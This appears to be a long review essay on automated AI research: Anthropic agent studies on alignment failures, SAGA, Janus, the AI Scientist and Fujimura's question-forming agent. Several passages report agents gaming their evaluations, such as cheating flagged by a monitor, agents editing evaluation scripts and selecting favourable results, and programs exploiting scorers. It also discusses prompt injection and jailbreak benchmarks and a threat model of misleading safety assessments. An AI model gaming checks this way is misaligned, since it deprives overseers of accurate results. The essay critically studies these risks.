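| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
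| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These results held up better than April's. For every failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did well in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds adversarial conversations with another and a judge rates the worst behaviour. A second Claude model read each method's code before it ran. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 became a reported result.

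In the paper's appendix, Chen and colleagues report that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic wrote in its August summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The methods passed the researchers' check because, with only 200 test prompts, it rejects only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropped "Reliably" from its title and makes the weaker claim that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

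The team also gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, 60 hours to improve a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's best training set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Both figures come from the Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, while the released model's training had much broader aims, so the similar results are weak evidence about overall alignment.

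### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had each published on one of the ten failures. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, and the average was 2.5 years. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal and submitted 30 in total, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

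Each human researcher wrote down an idea for somebody else to implement and never saw a result, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts on each failure. The geometric mean makes the lack of feedback a particular disadvantage, because an idea that fixes two benchmarks but not the third scores zero, and its author cannot repair it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The 6.4 hours also mean that, on average, the agents' early attempts did not beat the best human idea.

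Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap and the humans closing 20 percent. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all the proposals from six researchers. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method performed 20 percent better than the best human one. Whether that means 20 percent or 20 percentage points, the best human idea closed more than 60 percent of the gap on the first attempt. It also shared a core mechanism with the agents' best method, which was to train the model to answer the same way under pressure as it does without it.

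Chen and colleagues read this as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They do not treat it as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and each researcher cost $150, so there is a case for letting agents do the searching even if researchers have better first ideas. A fairer comparison would give researchers the same 150 attempts, perhaps with agents to write their code. It would also include people from leading laboratories, who may have stronger ideas, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

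### How much direction the agents needed

In April, Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. In one team, they gave each agent a different starting direction, which they deliberately kept short and vague. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one: "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model already knows without using labels. Another direction suggested tools for examining a model's internal workings, and a third suggested weighting some training examples more than others. The second team got no directions. The directed team improved much faster and finished higher, but the undirected team still reached almost triple the researchers' score of 0.23, which puts it somewhere below 0.69.

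The undirected agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse. To measure it, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. At each point in the run they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If all nine agents work in one family, H is 0. If seven are in self-training and the other two are each in a family of their own, H is about 1 bit, the same as an even split between two families. Nine agents in nine different families would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, the maximum for a team of that size. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team and stayed higher in the directed one.

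The measure is rough because it counts two very different ideas in the same family as no variety. The larger weakness is that the comparison uses only one team of each kind. Agents in a team read each other's findings, so nine agents are not independent trials, and a second undirected team might have started with a luckier idea. Chen and colleagues repeated runs under identical conditions in August, while testing which tools the agents needed, and the results varied more than the differences they were trying to measure.

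More detailed instructions made the agents perform worse, at least in the preliminary runs from which Wen and colleagues developed their system. One version told agents to propose ideas, plan, write code, do a quick trial, train in full, analyse and repeat. Agents following this workflow went on to full training even when an idea depended on an untested assumption, whereas agents without it first designed a small experiment to check the assumption. In another version, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which leaned heavily towards self-training. Many of the ideas sounded principled but turned out not to work after the agents had already committed to them.

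Claude wrote those ideas, so their failure does not show that specific ideas from experts would fail too. The August study tested this with thirty runs that each began from one researcher's full proposal. The agents had to implement the proposal faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In thirty other runs, the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups of runs did about equally well.

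A further test on jailbreaks was closer to April's design. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different one. Different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, about what ten methods from one family and one from another would give. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the difference was within the margin of error.

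So detailed direction brought no benefit in either study, whether it specified the idea or the steps. Only the April study tested vague direction, because every human idea in August was a complete proposal. The August agents were also newer and began with a shared survey of published methods, and either difference could have made outside direction less useful. A person directing such a team has some reason to tell each agent where to look and let it find out what works there, but little reason to write the experiments herself.

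It's also unclear whether the vague directions had to come from a person. They seem to have helped by keeping the agents on different ideas, and a script that gave each agent one of the eleven families might have done the same. People also posed the problem, chose the two models, built the datasets and threw out the results that did not count. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, overlooks this work when he calls choosing directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". The work remains even if agents learn to choose their own directions, as they may already have done by August.

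### Designing evaluations as the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals" (evaluations). Their own experience supports this, since only one of their three datasets was fit for the search, despite substantial effort to make all three resistant to tricks.

The August study offers stronger evidence because it varied the benchmarks used to score the agents. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of the usual set. Its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0 percent on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on a third. Three larger teams, each given a different jailbreak benchmark, proposed 1,188 methods in total. Each team raised its own score, but the teams' best methods produced almost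 no average change on the benchmarks they had not worked on. Without a good choice of benchmarks, the researchers learned very little about jailbreaks from hundreds of experiments.

Side conditions mattered as much. In a seven-day run on a model with 32 billion parameters, twelve agents worked on ten safety problems at once. The highest-scoring submission got 48.02 and beat the official winner, which got 21.61, on nine of the ten problems. It lost because it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had foreseen that a model can look safer by refusing more, so they had added a check for this. Of the 73 submissions rejected in that run, 69 failed the check.

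Even with several benchmarks, the final gains in benchmark score may add little safety. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking for two failures, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. They audited only four methods per failure, so they leave open whether the gains level off.

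All this makes evaluation important, but it doesn't show that evaluation is the bottleneck, because neither study recorded how long people spent on each step. In the August study, much of the evaluation work was already done, because the researchers could choose from public benchmarks and check about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each by hand. The bottleneck claim is more convincing for new or rare failures, where no benchmark exists and agents have nothing to optimise.

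Agents might also take over the design of evaluations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI research. That would ease the shortage, but someone would still have to judge whether the new evaluations measure the right thing. An agent that designs its own test has more chances to make the errors that people had to catch in both studies.

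### Whether people move to vaguer problems

Wen and colleagues argue that automating work on well-specified problems would give researchers more time for "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment".

Neither study followed what the researchers did with the time they saved. If agents need good scores to work towards, a laboratory has a strong incentive to have those researchers build scores instead of pursuing vague problems directly. Jan Leike, a co-author of the April study, suggests in *Alignment is not solved* that for some less measurable problems, people could write a rubric, let agents optimise it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat. This work is useful and involves judgement, but it turns vague problems into gradable ones, and the parts that fit no rubric may still be neglected.

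People may hand over the vague problems too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues published by the UK's AI Security Institute, examines the plan of using agents to align their own successors. In the version it sets out, people and agents together estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming, and people delegate more of the research with each generation. Much of that research consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, which are hard to supervise. They argue that even agents with no intention of sabotage could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments". On this account, the first handover is fairly safe because people can check the results, and the danger comes when they hand over the rest because agents succeeded at gradable work.

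Anthropic hopes to get around this by having agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many fields, which people could then use to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work. But a method that reached 0.94 on maths and only 0.47 on code is not yet general, and nobody could calculate a PGR to check whether training an agent to judge fuzzy research had worked.

### Diversity in place of taste

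Sceptics of automated research often say that models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste means only picking directions that lead to good results, trying a diverse set of directions may be enough. Anthropic similarly suggests that agents that can run many cheap experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found.

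The April results give this some support. Agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so the team would have missed good methods if it had filtered the directions by its own judgment. One method, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", scored 0.75. It selects training examples partly by checking whether the teacher gave the same label to examples that the strong model represents as similar. However, people also wrote the list of nine directions that produced the diversity, and nobody tried a random list, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having different directions from the benefit of having sensible ones.

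In the August results, scores kept rising while variety stayed roughly flat or declined slightly, and 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique. These results do not suggest that diversity is what matters. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge found surprising, the winning method did much better in the audit on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents may have needed less variety because the survey of past work they read already reflected other researchers' taste. In single runs on sycophancy without internet access, agents closed 29.4 percent of the gap with the survey and 20.7 percent without it, though differences of that size also appear between identical runs.

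Trying many ideas can replace research taste only where each attempt takes little time and money. In April a training run took less than two hours, and in August about 30 minutes, so testing a bad idea wasted little. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works for days at a time, making each experiment long and expensive. For such cases, they propose training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, and improving agents' decisions about what to try first and when to stop, which people now leave to a researcher with good taste.

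## SAGA, where agents rewrite the scoring functions

In both Anthropic studies, people chose the benchmarks and the agents could only try to score well on them. The Scientific Autonomous Goal-evolving Agent, or SAGA, also lets agents rewrite the scoring functions. Du, Yu and colleagues introduced it in December 2025 in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* and later added laboratory results.

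Du and colleagues start from the premise that scientists rarely know at the start which numbers to optimise. A chemist might ask for high predicted potency, get molecules that nobody could make, add a term for ease of synthesis and search again. Any fixed score is an imperfect proxy, and an optimiser will exploit the differences between the score's predictions and reality. They argue that repairing the score by trial and error is the slow part of discovery, and SAGA is their attempt to automate it.

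Language models had written scoring functions before. In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 wrote reward functions, the code that rates a simulated robot's behaviour during training, and revised them after seeing the results. These rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one collection and on 15 of 20 in another, often while correlating only weakly with them. Researchers could recognise a good reward without trusting GPT-4 because the simulator showed whether the robot had done its task, but no simulator can show that a molecule is a safe new antibiotic.

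### Four modules and three modes

A scientist gives SAGA a goal in ordinary language. She can add background information, starting candidates, and some first objectives with the code to compute them. Four modules then work in turn:

1. The planner, which runs on GPT-5, compares the goal with the latest analysis and lists the objectives for the next round, with weights if needed.
2. The implementer finds or writes a scoring function for each objective. To write one, Claude Code searches the web for a method, programs it and tests it on sample candidates. If it finds no reliable way to compute an objective, the planner has to revise the list.
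3. The optimizer runs the inner loop. Depending on the task, it can be a language model that recombines molecules or an older search algorithm.
4. The analyzer writes code to examine the candidates, reports what is wrong with them and decides whether to stop.

The planner, implementer and analyzer make up the outer loop, and the three modes differ in how much of it a person controls.

| Mode | What the scientist decides during the run | What she leaves to the agents |
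|---|---|---|
| Co-pilot | Accepts or revises both the analysis and the new objectives | Writing the scoring functions and searching |
| Semi-pilot | Comments on the analysis and decides whether to continue, stop or change direction | Also choosing the objectives |
| Autopilot | Nothing | Everything, including when to stop |

### The antibiotic runs

For the antibiotic task, Du and colleagues asked for new small molecules that act against bacteria without harming human cells and that resemble plausible drugs. They supplied five starting objectives: high predicted antibacterial activity, low predicted toxicity, little resemblance to known antibiotics, none of the usual antibiotic building blocks, and similarity to compounds that a supplier can make. Ten machine-learning models trained on past screening results predicted antibacterial activity.

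When the optimizer worked alone with fixed objectives, it raised predicted activity but produced molecules with much lower drug-likeness, a standard score between 0 and 1 that combines properties such as molecular weight and solubility in fat.

The log of an autopilot run shows how this can happen. In the first round, mean predicted activity rose from 0.0008 to 0.1051, about 130-fold, while mean safety fell from 0.822 to 0.751 and mean drug-likeness from 0.779 to 0.725. SAGA multiplies a molecule's scores together, so a zero on any objective makes the combined score zero, but a large gain on one objective can outweigh small losses on others. Here, the product of the three averages still rose more than a hundredfold.

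The analyzer detected the trade-off, reporting a correlation of −0.37 between activity and drug-likeness. It also found primary amines in 80 percent of the most active molecules and morpholine rings in 40 percent. The body tends to break down both groups quickly. The planner responded with two new objectives.

One was a stricter drug-likeness score. It multiplies the standard score by 0.9 for every rotatable bond beyond six, by 0.98 for every 10 daltons of weight above 400, and by a further penalty if too few of the carbon atoms are saturated. A molecule with a standard score of 0.70, eight rotatable bonds, a weight of 450 daltons and enough saturated carbon gets 0.70 × 0.81 × 0.90, or about 0.51.

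The other measured metabolic stability. It starts at 1 and subtracts 0.15 for each primary amine, 0.12 for each morpholine ring, 0.18 for each phenol and 0.10 for each aldehyde or ketone. Du and colleagues report that experts confirmed it was correct, but it is crude as written. The search pattern for aldehydes and ketones also matches many ordinary amides, which are common in drugs and do not break down in the same way, so paracetamol loses 0.10 for its amide as well as 0.18 for its phenol. The optimizer can also reach a perfect score by replacing a listed group with an unlisted one that breaks down just as fast. And primary amines often help a compound get inside bacteria such as *E. coli*, so the new objective may have worked against the first one. A chemist could spot these problems in a few minutes because the score is a short list of rules, whereas a neural network that predicted stability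 would be much harder to inspect.

These two additions may not have helped much. In the main text, Du and colleagues credit them with raising the share of molecules that pass the scientists' evaluation. But in the supplement they write that objectives proposed after the first round brought no obvious improvement in pass rates, because the important ones had come early. Metabolic stability is not one of the eleven evaluation metrics, so the only evidence that it improved is the agents' own score.

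Stronger evidence for the evolved objectives is that REINVENT4, an established program for generating molecules, performed better with autopilot's final objectives than with the starting ones. The benefit therefore does not depend entirely on SAGA's own optimizer.

### What the laboratory found

The team tested 28 compounds on *E. coli*, adding polymyxin B nonapeptide to loosen the bacterium's outer membrane and let other molecules in. At 128 micrograms per millilitre, four of the 28 reduced growth by more than 80 percent. The most potent still worked at 16 micrograms, while the other three needed the full 128. Of these four, only compound 8, one of the three weaker ones, showed little toxicity to two kinds of human cell at its effective dose. Du and colleagues present it as a starting point that needs to be more potent and better at entering bacteria.

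Compound 8 is unlike any known antibiotic. Its Tanimoto similarity to the nearest one is 0.28, meaning the two molecules share 28% of the structural features found in either. Chemists in this field commonly treat a compound that scores below 0.4 as new.

The main text describes the 28 as "the top 28 molecules designed by SAGA". According to the supplement, however, the team took the designs that passed the evaluation, looked for close neighbours that two suppliers could provide, and scored those neighbours again. A human expert then picked which to test. The required similarity was only 0.6 for one supplier and 0.5 for the other. At 0.5, a compound and the original design share just half of their combined features. One of the two sets came entirely from co-pilot runs. The supplement also names a different bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, as the target of the set-up. The agents led the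 team to a promising region of chemistry, but finding compound 8 also depended on what the suppliers offered and what the expert selected.

The second laboratory test used nanobodies, small antibody fragments of a kind found in camels and their relatives. They were designed to bind PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to hold off the immune system. Three of the 24 designs bound it, with dissociation constants between 300 and 400 nanomolar (the concentration at which half the target is occupied, so lower means tighter binding). Du and colleagues then checked which computed scores would have predicted the binders. No single metric did so with statistical significance, but SAGA's composite score did (p = 0.03).

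The SAGA paper describes the composite as "clearly separating" binders from non-binders, which overstates the result. Three binders and 21 non-binders make 63 pairs of one binder and one non-binder. If the p-value comes from the same rank test used on the single metrics, the composite ranked the binder higher in roughly 53 to 56 of those pairs, so some non-binders outscored some binders. With only three binders, one mistaken measurement could remove the result.

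Samples this small can show that the process sometimes finds something real, but they can't give a precise hit rate. If the underlying hit rate is constant, 4 out of 28 is compatible with any rate from 4 to 33 percent, and 3 out of 24 with 3 to 32 percent. The results also don't show that rewriting the objectives helped, because the team made no compounds or nanobodies from a search with fixed objectives. Even a matching group of 28 might not have settled the question. If that group had produced one hit instead of four, chance alone would still produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

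### Autopilot against the assisted modes

Du and colleagues compared the modes only on computed metrics, with three runs of each mode for most tasks. Autopilot usually did about as well as the modes with more human involvement. On antibiotics, all three modes did about equally well, which Du and colleagues attribute to their proposing much the same objectives. Another task was to design enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch genes on, that would be active only in a line of liver cells. Autopilot matched the assisted modes on that and did better on diversity and stability. On superhard materials, it was comparable on all five metrics. The exception was the design of chemical separation plants, where results varied more when humans were less involved, because the search was sensitive to the weights on the objectives.

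Autopilot, which had no scientist involved during the run, may have kept up partly because people had already put much of their advice into the prompt. The enhancer prompt included suggested objectives for known DNA motifs and for stability, and in the co-pilot run the scientist intervened mainly to insist on those same two. The antibiotic prompt included requests for drug-likeness and a suitable molecular weight.

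The evaluation metrics were also less independent of the search objectives than they sound. Du and colleagues kept them hidden from the agents, but four of the eleven antibiotic metrics measure the same quantities as the starting objectives, including predicted activity. If the activity model overrates a molecule, that molecule therefore scores well in both the search and the evaluation. In the co-pilot run, the scientist told SAGA to add a standard score for ease of synthesis, which is also one of the eleven. If anything, this should have favoured co-pilot, yet co-pilot did not come out ahead.

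The nanobodies offer the best sign of a human contribution. In co-pilot mode, a scientist required the main binding loop to contain a helix, an unusual shape for that loop. In semi-pilot mode, a scientist asked only for a more reliable structure there, and the planner chose the helix itself. The published autopilot run never added a helix objective. The design that bound most strongly in the laboratory is predicted to have a helix in that loop. Du and colleagues do not say which mode produced the 24 designs, but this one's helix probably came from a scientist's feedback.

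### How much of the goal-setting was automated

Of the four choices in setting a goal, SAGA's agents decided much of the score and nearly all of the method. People still chose the question, writing the goal and deciding in advance whether the answer would be a small molecule, a nanobody or a stretch of DNA. Du and colleagues list this among SAGA's limits, since a system asked to cure a disease would first have to work out which kind of drug to look for.

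People also limited how much the planner could change the scoring function. The nanobody prompt made eight objectives compulsory, so the planner could add objectives and change weights but could not drop any of the eight. For separation plants, people instructed the planner to keep product purity as the focus. People and agents both judged the results. In autopilot, the analyzer decided when to stop, but chemists set the thresholds for a passing molecule, an expert chose what to test, and laboratory staff found out whether it worked.

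The name "goal-evolving" therefore somewhat overstates what the system does, since it changes its scores while the research goal stays as people set it. Still, the analyzer found the metabolism problem by examining its own best candidates, although the antibiotic prompt never mentions metabolism. An autoresearch agent that noticed a flaw in bits per byte would not be allowed to act on it.

### Checking a score that an agent wrote

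Du and colleagues tested the implementer by having it write scoring functions that people had already written, then comparing the two versions on random molecules. The versions agreed closely, which shows that the code measures the property it is named for. The test doesn't show whether that property is worth optimising, or how the code behaves on the unusual molecules that turn up late in a search.

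Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of that second danger in *Janus*. They trained a model on close variants of a natural fluorescent protein to predict brightness, then used its predictions to guide a search. As the search moved away from the training variants, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

Their system, Janus, also has language models write and revise scoring programs, but gives those programs less power, using them only to choose which candidates get the resource-intensive test. Janus discards a program's prediction once the test result is in, and a candidate can become a parent of later ones only if the test shows it is valid. Janus rates each scoring program mainly by how well its top picks match the best tested candidates. It also sends some candidates to the test unranked, in case all the programs underrate the same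 good candidates.

Across five engineering tasks, such as fast battery charging and network traffic control, Janus needed on average 59 percent fewer resource-intensive tests to get 99 percent of the improvement that a search without scoring programs achieved. The reductions ranged from 17 to 83 percent. These tests were themselves simulations, so Liu and colleagues have not yet shown the same reduction with physical experiments. Janus also doesn't help projects that have no trustworthy tests, because it only reduces the number of such tests they need.

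Google runs a version of this arrangement on live users. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini agents that write new reward definitions for YouTube's recommender, which determine what the ranking model learns to optimize. A fast loop screens the proposals on past data, and a slow loop tests a few of them in live experiments, judging them by ranked "north star" metrics and limits on side effects. Several changes have reached production. The live experiments check the agents' rewards, but the north star metrics are business metrics, and the system's designers acknowledge that nobody can observe user satisfaction directly, so a reward that kept people watching without pleasing them could pass.

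Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tried letting the scores check one another. Their agents designed solvers for a family of logic puzzles, and the aim was to solve ever larger ones. Testing every solver on large puzzles would cost too much, so the system used 42 different objectives for judging solvers. Agents wrote most of these, and all 42 voted:

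1. Each objective ranks all the solvers.
2. A rank correlation, from −1 to 1, measures how far each pair of objectives agrees.
3. Each objective gets a weight equal to its median agreement with the others, or zero if that is negative. Older objectives count for less.
4. A solver's final score is the weighted average of its ranks.

The vote did guard against one kind of mistake, trusting an extrapolation too far. One solver ranked 172nd in the vote but second under an objective supplied by an expert. That objective extrapolated from small puzzles to large ones, and it ranked the solver highly because its results on small puzzles followed a neat curve, though nobody had tested the solver beyond 320 variables.

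However, the vote did not clearly produce better solvers. In a follow-up experiment, two runs with the expert's objective alone reached puzzles of 2,560 and 640 variables. A run with voting reached 1,280, and the original search with voting had reached 1,810. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that voting gives a stable ranking, but there are too few runs to tell whether it gives more dependable results than a single good objective.

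Voting also rewards agreement whether or not the majority is right. The agents that wrote objectives all ran on the same language model, so their objectives may share its errors, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish an informed majority from an echo chamber. Another agent reviews the objectives and adjusts their weights, but it runs on the same model. People chose the measure used to compare runs, which was the largest size at which a solver solved more than half the puzzles. In preliminary trials with fewer restrictions, agents drifted from the goal, edited the evaluation scripts and selected favourable results.

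Another option is to have a separate agent look for cheating. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent reads each program that has passed evaluation and checks whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents of new ones. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes a critic that reviews the scoring set-up before a search begins. The critic caught many common loopholes, but new ones still appeared regularly during the runs, such as a program that changed what "length" meant for a list. This kind of inspection suits programs because the exploit is visible in the code, but a molecule that a toxicity model wrongly rates as safe has no code that would reveal the error.

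*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about automated research in general. It argues that language models bring some common sense to an optimisation loop but still hack rewards, and that replication, proof, experiment and expert scrutiny protect science. Without new laboratory tests, expert scrutiny and old experiments can still provide a check on an antibiotic score. A chemist can read the metabolic stability rules and notice the amides. She can also test whether the score correctly ranks existing drugs with known breakdown rates. That would catch errors on ordinary molecules but could miss errors on unfamiliar ones. The fluorescent protein model was also reliable on proteins similar to its training data, and SAGA's task was to find molecules unlike any known antibiotic.

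## Systems in which agents choose the research question

SAGA's agents could rewrite the score, but people had already chosen what the agents should look for. Some systems leave part of that choice to agents. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions: where to look, which question to ask there, and which results to show to others. In Fujimura's system, a coding agent picks a question, carries out the study and writes the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which does the same within machine learning. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tests Station, in which six agents form a small research community.

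| System | Who set the area | Who chose the question | Who chose what others saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, workshop test | People | Agents, with people filtering the ideas | People |
| Fujimura's five final runs | A person, in one or two sentences | An agent | Nobody, since Fujimura reports every run |
| Station | People | People chose the main question, agents the narrower ones | An agent wrote the reports, and people screened the findings on two of the five tasks |

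### The case against fixed objectives

The best-known argument for leaving the question open comes from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who worked on evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve designs by variation and selection. If a search for a simulated robot that can escape a maze keeps only the robots that get closest to the exit, it will get stuck when there is a dead end right beside the exit. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tried a search that ignores the exit and keeps robots that behave differently from earlier ones. This approach did significantly better than searching with an objective, both in mazes and in teaching a two-legged robot to walk.

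Lehman and Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious the objective, the less a score based on it can guide the search. The early steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like it, so a search that keeps only what resembles the goal discards them. Their book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, gives examples from technology. Nobody invented the first engine with aeroplanes in mind, and the microwave oven came from radar, after the engineer Percy Spencer noticed in 1946 that a radar tube had melted the chocolate in his pocket.

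These examples are all successes, and the book's argument would be stronger with a count of the unplanned inventions that led nowhere. Fixed objectives don't always prevent surprises. *AI Finds A Way*, which Lehman co-wrote, recounts how AlphaGo, a program trained to win at Go, played a move in 2016 that broke the conventions human players learn. But few research problems are like Go, where the score is the goal itself and a program can play millions of games.

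Spencer's story also depends on somebody recognising that melted chocolate mattered more, for the moment, than radar. An agent would need permission to change the question and the judgement to see when it should, and most current methods give it neither. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) finds that these methods assume a fixed objective, and recommends novelty-seeking methods that could produce new questions as well as answers. Even *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), which compares research agents to programs that use unusual inputs to find software faults, covers only what happens after somebody has supplied a problem.

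### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with university researchers, and *Nature* published the paper in March 2026. In the template mode, one of the system's two modes, a person supplies working code for a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. A language model, prompted to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student", proposes batches of ideas that vary or extend earlier ones. It scores each idea out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, then searches the literature for up to ten rounds and discards any that are too close to published work.

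In the open-ended mode, the system writes proposals that resemble paper abstracts, checks them against the literature and programs the experiments without any starting code. It works through a first trial, tuning, the main experiments and a final stage that removes parts of the method to see which matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising version to build on.

Lu and colleagues tested this mode at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the system the workshop's theme, which was the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. People filtered the output at every stage and chose three papers to submit, based on fit with the theme, correct code and correct formatting. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that a few of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

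One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not reach the threshold. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference, and the team thought none of its papers was good enough for the main conference. At a 70 percent rate, three typical submissions would produce about two acceptances on average, and one or none about 22 percent of the time. The test therefore shows that the system could write an acceptable workshop paper in 2025, but not how often it could do so.

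Lu and colleagues point out that without the filtering the system would have written the same papers, along with others and at greater cost. This is a good response to doubts that the system wrote the papers, but it is less useful for assessing how well agents choose questions, because reviewers saw only ideas that people had already judged suitable.

The team also built an automated reviewer that could in principle do some of the filtering. Lu and colleagues compared it with human reviewers in an experiment at another conference, and both had a balanced accuracy of 66 percent (the average of their accuracy on good and on bad papers). But the human reviewers wrongly accepted 17 percent of the bad papers and wrongly rejected 52 percent of the good ones, while the automated reviewer, on papers from 2025, wrongly accepted 52 percent and wrongly rejected 17 percent. A laboratory that used it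 to decide what to release would publish about half of the papers that a conference would reject.

### Fujimura's question-forming procedure

Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, set out to leave the choice of question to an agent and to report whatever came of it. The research agent is Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol. It receives about 7,300 words of instructions, which name no topic but hint at societal problems that open data could help with, and a separate procedure for forming a question:

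1. Write down the first three ideas that come to mind. They may stay in, but they can score at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. List at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, describe what each makes possible, and look outside computer science for people who could use it to make a judgement they couldn't make before. Write at least twelve questions from this.
3. Revise or drop any question that doesn't need the new technology, that others have already studied with it, whose answer follows from definitions, or that no public data can check. Drop any that the agent lacks the tools to study, or whose answer would not change a decision.
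4. Search for earlier work on the best five questions, try out the best three briefly, and score all of them.
5. Ask a different model to criticise the best five, without showing it the scores.
6. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

The agent does the checking and scoring itself, and nothing enforces the rules. In one run, it kept a question that, according to its own record, somebody could have studied before 2024.

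The five final runs produced 77 candidate questions and five papers. The agent worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours on each first draft, and no person gave research advice. One paper is about whether yearly satellite data can detect gains and losses of tree cover. Another is about how much can be learned from published weather forecasts about the chance that several places pass a temperature threshold together. The other three are about crop diversity in Switzerland and wetlands in the United States. Four of the five use the same new kind of satellite data.

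Criticism from the second model never changed which question the agent chose, but it changed how the agent measured the answer in every run. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed each draft, re-ran the study and reproduced the numbers. It found problems mostly in the interpretation. In one wetland study, scrambled data improved the results about as much as the real satellite data. The agent had written a rule for that case before seeing the results, but did not apply it in the abstract. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established an effect.

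Two further models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, read only the finished papers and reviewed each one twice. Gemini rated all five at workshop level. Muse Wonder gave that rating in three of its ten reviews and "borderline" in the other seven. Neither gave any paper a clear yes for the main track of a top venue. The average novelty score was 3.0 out of 5 from Gemini and 2.2 from Muse Wonder. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the main answer was rated partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura concludes that the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't settled in advance.

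No human expert has yet rated the papers, and nobody has calibrated the AI reviewers' scores against human decisions. Lu and colleagues' automated reviewer was lenient, so "workshop level" may be too high a rating. Fujimura also discloses changing the plan partway through, by counting a pilot run after seeing three later results and by cancelling the last planned run.

### Control through framing

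Before the final runs, Fujimura did 13 development runs, changing the instructions between them. The table shows five of these.

| Run | Model | What the instructions said about the area | Candidate questions | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, with problems of the AI era welcome | 9 of 16 on AI or tools for agents | Errors in coding agents' editing tools |
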